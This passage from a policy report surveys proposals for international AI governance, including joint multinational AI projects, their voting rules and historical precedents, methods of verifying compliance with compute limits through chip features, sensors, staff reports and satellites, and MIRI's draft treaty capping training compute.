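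Commercial interests can weaken export controls or make them favour a country's own companies. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his to restrict chip exports. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist tighter controls. The November rule favours American companies, because a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Nuclear suppliers also made an exception in 2008, when they agreed, at American urging, to sell to India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons.

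Belfield's reply is more convincing for countries like Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. The United States is not trying to hold them back as rivals, and a published standard would be easier to plan around than American licence rules that changed direction twice in two years. But his agreement only forbids sales to states that fail the standard, without obliging anyone to sell to states that pass. Adding that obligation, and letting the agency decide which states pass, would make the offer much more credible, but the United States would have to give up much of its freedom to choose who gets chips.

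The agreement would also need to limit the harm to ordinary users in countries that fail its requirements. Belfield mentions the possible compromise of selling these countries chips with restricted connections, which would be hard to join into a large training cluster. Hospitals and businesses could still run existing models on these chips, but anyone who had obtained a dangerous model could run it on them too.

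## Joint development by several states (2024–2025)

The designs described so far leave frontier AI to companies and try to control those companies from outside. Other proposals would have states build it together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow only a single international body to train advanced models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examine an "international monopoly" as one of several options, without settling on it. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build their own models without the United States or China.

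| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | International monopoly | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the cluster | The consortium, at a secure site in a neutral country | The partnership, on US soil | An international body that controls advanced chips | Members, at a few core sites |
| Who decides | Left open | The US government, after consulting the others | The body, under international agreements | Appointed managers, overseen by members |
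| Who gets the model | Signatories share the benefits, but few see the research | Users or licensed organisations in member countries | All states benefit, subject to rules | Members choose, probably through licences |
| Rival projects | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Join, or wait for older chips | Cannot get the hardware | Carry on |

### How the projects would work

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that were equally capable and could be proved safe. It would build something stronger only after finding such a proof. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which would be very hard for a company with competitors to do. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, so the wait could be long. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines, because MAGIC could begin with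 narrow systems built for particular research tasks. Sharing these results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them.

Cloud companies in member states would have to refuse any training run outside the consortium that exceeded the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to leave most AI development unaffected. But training GPT-4 took 20 times the limit, and on the assumptions used earlier, about 290 H100s would reach the limit in 100 days. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit further as algorithms improved. They set aside whether governments would ever agree to this.

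Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot to train one frontier model. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so members would commit in advance to buying the next generation. After training the model, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Users could access the model through the partnership's own servers, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to power stations. His International AI Agency would monitor the licence holders for copying of the weights, though copying a file is harder to detect than diverting fuel.

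Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. The partnership would pass these chips on once it had the next generation. Private developers could join, build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones. Rival projects would not be banned, but the arrangement would come close to a ban for a company that wants to stay at the frontier.

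### Three precedents

The idea of a monopoly goes back to March 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US State Department, rejected a system in which states would keep their own nuclear plants under inspection. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the report predicted endless disputes over which nuclear work was harmless. It proposed that an international authority control the whole process, starting with the uranium mines.

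Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

An AI monopoly would face the same dispute over who concedes first. The United States would have to give up its lead, and China would have to stop trying to catch up before it knew whether the new body would treat it fairly. Emery-Xu and colleagues see one difference in AI's favour: the economics of frontier AI may concentrate it in very few hands anyway. A monopoly might then emerge without a treaty, and states would bargain over who ran it.

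CERN is a more successful example. Its European founders pooled their money in the 1950s because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and they made a separate decision on each larger machine. Belfield sees the cost of AI clusters as a similar pressure to pool money. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so its members have little to lose if a rival learns from its research. A frontier AI project would have to guard its work more closely. Belfield concludes that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable.

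Belfield thinks the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35, is a closer match. Lockheed Martin leads it for the US government, and allies take part in three tiers. A country's tier reflects what it pays and affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and when it gets its aircraft. He puts the initial research and development cost at $400 billion, although that is nearer to the American estimate for developing and buying the whole fleet. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

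The F-35 also shows how weak a junior partner's position can be. The United States withheld the aircraft's source code from every partner, including Britain, which had committed about $2 billion to development. In 2019 it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkey had invested in the programme and made parts for it. An ally that helped pay for a frontier model would want firmer guarantees about the weights than the F-35 partners had about the aircraft.

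### Who would decide?

Belfield considers several decision rules. Under consensus, any member could block a training run, so the most cautious government would determine how fast the project moved. This might suit a project meant to be careful, but a member could also hold up urgent work to win a concession on something else. One vote per state, as in the IAEA's General Conference, would appeal to small countries, but the United States would probably refuse because countries that had contributed almost nothing could outvote it. Votes linked to contributions, as at the World Bank, would reassure the main funders but leave poorer members with little influence.

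Belfield expects the United States to insist on the fourth rule, under which it consults the others and then decides. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain afterwards, and leave. He argues that the threat of leaving would restrain the United States. But the United States would host and guard the cluster, so an ally that left would avoid further payments but lose access to the model.

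*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, works out a compromise in more detail. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, which covered every continent by 1969. The United States started in 1964 with about 60% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. Its allies accepted this poor deal in return for a promise to renegotiate, and they got better terms, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40%.

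Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would divide the shares in an AI project as follows:

- The United States would have 52%.
- Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would have 15% between them.
- Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would have 10%.
- Other investors could buy the remaining 23%, though only states could vote.

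A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually act alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If states held all the shares, the United States would need nearly 15 percentage points of the vote from others, and the support of at least five other founders, to take any of these steps. The other states could together block a release, but they could not order one because they would lack even a simple majority.

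To keep the host country from ignoring votes, Forethought proposes putting half the data centres outside the United States and giving every founder's leaders a switch that could shut the data centres down. It also proposes encrypting the model weights and splitting them among the founders, if this is technically feasible. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because today's chips generally need readable weights to run a model.

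### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and an American national one on seven properties. A rank of 1 is best.

| Property | Allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
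| Sum | 10 | 16 | 16 |

Belfield does not add up the ranks himself, and the sums are less decisive than they look. The ranks are his own judgements, and adding them treats every property as equally important and every gap between ranks as the same size. The partnership keeps its lead over the private project until feasibility counts four times as much as each other property. But a project that never happens has none of the other six advantages, so it makes little sense to add feasibility to the other ranks.

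The result also depends heavily on how China would react, because two rows, "non-adversarial" and "peaceful", largely concern a rival's response. If an alliance with most of the world's best chips would alarm China most and a private project least, the private and allied projects would trade places in those two rows, with the national project in the middle, and each of the three would have a sum of 14.

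The rank for misuse also seems generous. Belfield argues that allies and companies would notice an abuse of power and object, whereas a national project could hide it. But if the US government makes the final decisions, these partners could object but would have limited power to stop the abuse.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that, at the 2026 G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks. Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would still fall far short of a shared cluster.

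### The case for a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring than a limit on training. Under a limit, states and companies keep their large clusters, and inspectors have to find out what each one is computing. Under a monopoly, only the international body may have a large cluster, so inspectors only have to check whether any others exist, whatever they are computing.

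This works only if nobody else needs a large cluster, but inference needs large clusters too. The body could run the world's inference itself, but then every hospital and business that used advanced AI would depend on one supplier. If it let others keep clusters for inference, inspectors would again have to check that nobody was training on them. Chips with restricted connections might help. A limit as low as MAGIC's would make inspection much harder, because inspectors would have to find groups of about 300 chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that a monopoly on the best systems would not be enough if modest AI could help someone build a biological weapon. In that case the world would need some form of global verification anyway. The claimed advantage is real for very large training runs but looks small for anything less.

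But concentrating so much power is dangerous, because a state or group of states could capture the body and exclude the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as a scientific agency with nuclear material would have no missiles. I find this less reassuring for AI, because a body with a model that can break into computer networks would not need missiles. Their ideas for checks are more promising, such as requiring several powers to supply a digital key before a training run can start. They also suggest building the site where any major power could destroy it, which would discourage a takeover but also let one angry government wreck the project.

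Theft is another worry. One site is easier to guard than many, but a successful thief would get the best model in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the site off from the internet and let scientists see only parts of the work. They point out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its nature secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The project did not keep the secret from the Soviet Union, however, and one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. Belfield notes that Fuchs was a British citizen, and cases like his make the US government nervous about foreign staff.

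Belfield would put American security services in charge, but he admits that staff might then have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and submit to checks on their finances and private lives. He also concedes that many good researchers would go elsewhere and that the work would slow down.

A rival left outside might fear the project enough to attack it. Belfield thinks an alliance would be less frightening than a purely American effort, because a president could not easily persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also send China edited risk assessments and notice of its training runs. This is a sensible answer to the fear of sudden attack, but it does little about the fear of falling permanently behind. The partnership would make that fear worse by pooling Western talent and taking the best chips. MAGIC would avoid this problem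 by admitting China, if members could accept Chinese scientists near the research.

### Can states still afford the frontier?

Belfield's case for sharing costs has weakened quickly. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a training run of 10^29 FLOP might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote that a company spending that much would be "betting the company". But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Although some of that will pay for ordinary data centres and investors may lose patience, the largest companies evidently do not need governments' money to reach this scale. They might value help with electricity, building permits and security more.

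If companies can raise the money, states could buy shares in them instead of building a rival. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes wide international shareholding in one or more AI companies, under rules set by a government. This would be quicker to arrange than a rival project and would spread the profits. However, countries too poor to buy many shares would gain little, and foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government.

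For middle powers, private spending is a more serious problem. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but a developer also has to pay for experiments, failures and the next generation. Abecassis and colleagues themselves note in their memo that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. They count more than €20 billion in EU commitments. At their planned rate, the four American companies will spend that much in less than two weeks.

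The hardware may also come late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, being ready by 2027. The EU opened its call for seven only in July 2026, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports. If five did open on time with 500,000 chips in all, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40% of its rated speed, together they could repeat Grok 4's training in about a month. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading run in 2027 would take them about two years. Newer chips would shorten this, but splitting the training across distant sites would lengthen it. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train that way.

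Abecassis and colleagues reply that better methods can partly make up for having less compute, and that many leading researchers might return home to work on a project that serves the public. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return.

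Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, doubts that developers just behind the frontier can earn much, noting that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. But governments also have reasons besides profit to build a model. A partnership whose models were a year behind could still keep public services running if Washington cut off access to US models, and US officials did restrict or delay new models twice in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can together preserve some technological independence, although none alone can match the United States or China.

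Europe is now trying joint development on a small scale. On 2 December 2026 seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" European research. The lab will be non-profit and will receive public computing time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion that year. EFAI could explore new methods with this budget, but to build a frontier model it would need far more money or a much cheaper way of training.

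## How compliance could be checked (2023–2026)

Every design described so far needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Members of a joint project must know that no rival has a secret cluster, and inspectors must know what the chips in a data centre have been computing. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has looked for ways to check these things without making developers hand over their models.

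### Checking a training run from its records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one of the earliest schemes. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It would work as follows:

1. Each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the weights change at all. Inspectors cannot work out the weights from the hash, but they would notice if the developer later showed them different weights.
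2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, code, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. On computers that both sides trust, they repeat short stretches of the training and check that each snapshot leads to the next.

Random sampling works best against very large runs. Suppose the world has 17.1 million H100s, in line with Stanford HAI's count. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 29,000 of them for 100 days, or one chip in 590. Inspectors who checked about 1,800 chips in that time would have a 95% chance of finding one that took part. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would need only 790 chips, or one in about 21,600, and inspectors would have to check 65,000 for the same chance of finding one. On different assumptions, Shavit estimated that catching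 a run of this size would take 232,000 samples a year and 232 inspectors. An international agency could afford that, but each tenfold cut in the size of the run would require about ten times as many samples.

The transcripts are the less certain part, because repeating a stretch of training gives only approximately the same weights and nobody has proved that checks would always catch a forged transcript. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the existing methods as heuristic. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would be stronger, but Shavit found that it would take too much computing at this scale.

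### Four things to prove

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. They assume that developers and cloud companies must declare what large clusters they have and how they use them. Inspectors then have to establish that:

- the declared work is what really took place, so that a given model did come from the stated code and data;
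- the declared work follows the rules, for example because the model passed the required safety tests;
- known data centres have done no other large jobs;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

All this applies only to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the effective detection rate would be 30%.

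Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Protection of secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model behind each job | Chips release signed results and keep the rest encrypted | Some are on sale, but probably not secure against states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Sealed computers analyse the data and release only a finding | Need development; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
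| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and other signs of activity | Readings go to sealed computers for analysis | Need development, mainly of ways to interpret the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Staff report only on agreed subjects | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Inspectors ask only agreed questions | Could start soon |
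| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | None | Already in use |

Several layers of verification are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have an even chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, all three will miss one violation in eight. If all three rely on the same software in the same chip, a single flaw could defeat them all, and inspectors would still miss half of all violations.

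### Checks inside the chip

Two existing features matter most here. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret inputs, so that each learns the result but neither sees the other's inputs. With both, a chip could sign a certificate for every job, confirming which code and data produced which model. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run private safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

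Security features built into chips offer the most direct way to observe a chip's work, but their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Chipmakers designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, which is much easier than resisting a government that owns the chips. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

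According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's confidential computing also covers only work on a single chip. A frontier training run links many thousands of chips.

Other proposals would have chips count their own operations, which would make compute thresholds much easier to check. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. The cheapest option is to adapt counters that the H100 already has, but engineers designed those to find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them.

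The security blocks would also shut the chip down unless someone regularly renewed its licence. They would then enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Researchers have suggested requiring the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, which may make perfect protection unnecessary. Even a state with an advanced laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could open a random sample to look for damage. A compromise during design or manufacture would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore have reason to distrust chips designed or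 made in each other's countries.

### Devices outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of this distrust. A network tap records a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with what the declared job should produce. Physical sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If chips use more power than their declared jobs need, or the jobs seem to take too long, the chips have probably been running something else. Inspectors cannot tell from sensor data what a job was, so they would also rerun parts of it, as in Shavit's scheme.

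Both sides could agree on a simple, public design, watch the devices being made and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. Factories that make older kinds of chip could produce the devices. For these reasons, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused effort.

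Baker and colleagues are more cautious. Precise measurements might require a device on every AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. Taps that capture all the traffic would need changes to networking equipment whose design is secret. Nobody has fully worked out how to tell from the outside what a chip has been doing. Simple sensors on each server rack could come sooner, so Harack and colleagues may be right about some of the hardware, but power readings are of limited use until analysts can interpret them.

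The readings will always have some margin of error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5% margin equals 5,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power could train a more capable model. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

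Software can also sort jobs by type. In tests with cooperative users, programs that looked at power use, network traffic and similar signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training runs were rare. If a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs, software that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction will find nine or ten of the training runs and raise about 50 false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who are trying to mislead them.

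### What staff might reveal

Developing frontier AI takes many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529 and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a serious violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance of a report might be much lower.

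Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. To limit leaks, employees would say whether some of their employer's declarations were true, without describing the technology. Interviews might also expose staff who were trying to hide something, since a large group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

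Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other members must take the agencies' word for what they find. A country without a capable intelligence agency of its own might still trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would want to expose the other's violations.

These methods need little new technology, so an agreement made quickly would probably have to begin with them. They also support the technical checks, because anyone who tampered with chips or sensors would usually need help. They may become less effective as AI takes over more research and engineering, since fewer people would know what a company was doing.

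### Finding large sites from above

Satellite images are useful mainly for detecting hidden data centres and false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, including the company Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the centre's steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only in August.

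Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company was legally allowed only 15 temporary ones. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. An international inspectorate would want to do the same on a larger scale, comparing sites with their permits and getting breaches corrected.

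Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, this gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. If a site needs two kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that range corresponds to 100,000 to 250,000 chips. Such an estimate can establish that a site is very large, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a particular training run stayed below a threshold.

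Satellite images are better for monitoring a known site than for finding a new one, because a data centre can look like any other industrial building. Thermal images may help, and in March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Baker and colleagues still treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, since inspectors could miss small or well-hidden sites. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would work even if the owner spread them over many small sites, though inspectors would still have to locate the millions already sold.

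### Checking where a chip is

One way to track a chip is to measure how fast it replies. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers at most 300 km per millisecond. If the chip is 1,000 km away, the message and the reply travel 2,000 km in total and need at least 2,000 ÷ 300, or about 6.7 milliseconds. In general:

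- greatest possible distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 600 km. Replies to several servers in different places narrow down the area further. (Belfield, who wants such checks in his Secure Chips Agreement, refers to microseconds. This is a slip, since light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond.)

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables seldom run straight. The round trip to a chip 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Since a signal at the full speed of light could reach a chip 1,500 km away and return in that time, the reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km. The servers must therefore be fairly close to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that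 several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

In April 2026 the same paper rated software versions of this check as achievable soon, but versions built into tamper-resistant hardware as still needing research. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. It would be valuable for export controls, because a chip sold to Malaysia could not be moved much farther away and still appear to be there. Like a registry, it would not reveal who was using the chip over the internet.

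### What is ready, and when the rest might be

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates ways of checking compliance by how close they are to being usable. It considers inspectors' visits to data centres ready for use, provided governments let them in. It gives the same rating to measuring a site's total power use, studying trade statistics for signs of smuggling and asking cloud companies for billing records. Registries and software location checks need engineering but no fundamental research. Operation counters, reliable training transcripts and security features that could withstand a hostile state still require research. The paper gives its lowest rating, "speculative", to chips that would start a large training run only after several governments had approved it.

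Its main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception because it suits a treaty well and is ready now, but on its own it reveals little about computing beyond the number of chips.

The same paper cites an estimate that developing checks built into chips would take 18 months to four years, and spreading them widely another four years. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. The paper also estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for such features to be imposed until some time between 2032 and 2036, so the timing is tight. Rapid growth in AI compute might help, as it would with a registry. If the world's total grew 2.5 times a year, chips made before the new features arrived would hold only 16% of it after two years. This would require nearly all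 new chips, including Huawei's, to have the features.

Harack and colleagues tried to make their forecasts hold up under bad conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military uses. They then judged several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious work? |
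|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Joint projects do best in the table because partners can see what happens to their money and chips. But this visibility covers only the joint project. Proving that no member also has a secret project is as hard as enforcing a limit on training.

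Experts disagree widely about how feasible hardware checks between rival states are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some of this disagreement probably comes from experts applying different standards. A device that would stop a company from lying to its regulator is much easier to build than one that China could trust in an American data centre.

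Little money has gone into finding out who is right. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for work on guarantee processors, enough to buy about 120 H100 chips at their release price. They knew of another $2–10 million expected for hardware checks in 2025.

More research may not solve every verification problem. Rules for AI in weapons would have to cover moving devices that armed forces are determined to keep secret. Reliably detecting small-scale AI work could mean monitoring ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and that its purpose is to give governments time to prepare defences.

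### Secrets and the limits of proof

An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is following the rules can usually learn other sensitive information too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem makes arms control rare. Missile silos are large and fixed, so satellites can count them. A fermenter is harder to check because it may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. Data centres fall between the two because the buildings are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency.

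Even routine reports can reveal sensitive information. A record of chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley warns that a state must also consider what better AI could later extract from the reports it hands over now.

The most ambitious technical proposal is a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. In Harack and colleagues' version, the developer's own site first issues cryptographic commitments, which work much like Shavit's hashes. The developer then sends the code, data and weights to the neutral site in encrypted form. A program there checks that they match the commitments, runs the other side's tests and releases only the results.

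A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 125 bytes of information, whereas a frontier model can take up terabytes, so nobody could steal the model through these results. A single answer could still reveal something sensitive, such as whether a model can do a particular military task, so both states would have to agree on which questions the tests may include. It is also unclear which country could host a building that both would trust in a crisis.

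Daley thinks improvements in one part of verification can make another part worse. A state that fears spying limits access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government.

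Daley's main historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. If there had been 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 4% chance of finding it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. They would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but even seven visits could not have guaranteed finding the test, so each government was deciding how much doubt to accept.

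They also disagreed about how inspections would work, among other things, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks. States could likewise limit an AI agreement to what satellites and power meters can confirm, leaving out whatever requires access to the computing itself.

Negotiators would have to agree on how large a secret training run they need to detect, with what probability and how soon. The agreement must also offer something both sides want. Daley observes that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country ahead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

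Technical work can begin before politicians agree. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI companies, chipmakers, government agencies and independent scientists to run similar tests, but in short cycles, and suggests that national or unofficial teams could start them.

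## A treaty that caps training (2025)

Nearly all the designs so far would let work on frontier AI continue under a licence, an inspectorate or a joint project, but a cap on training compute would stop it. Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap in 2023 in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a far more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

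Their case rests on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They write that many experts put this risk at around 10%, far more than governments tolerate in other fields. They also believe that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign, but want a text ready if that changes.

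### What the agreement would do

The draft has different rules for training runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, listed methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

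For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

People could keep using existing models of any size. They could also update them using up to 10^23 FLOP, but that is only a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the largest models would probably become outdated.

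Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by a fast network, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters would move them to shared sites and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

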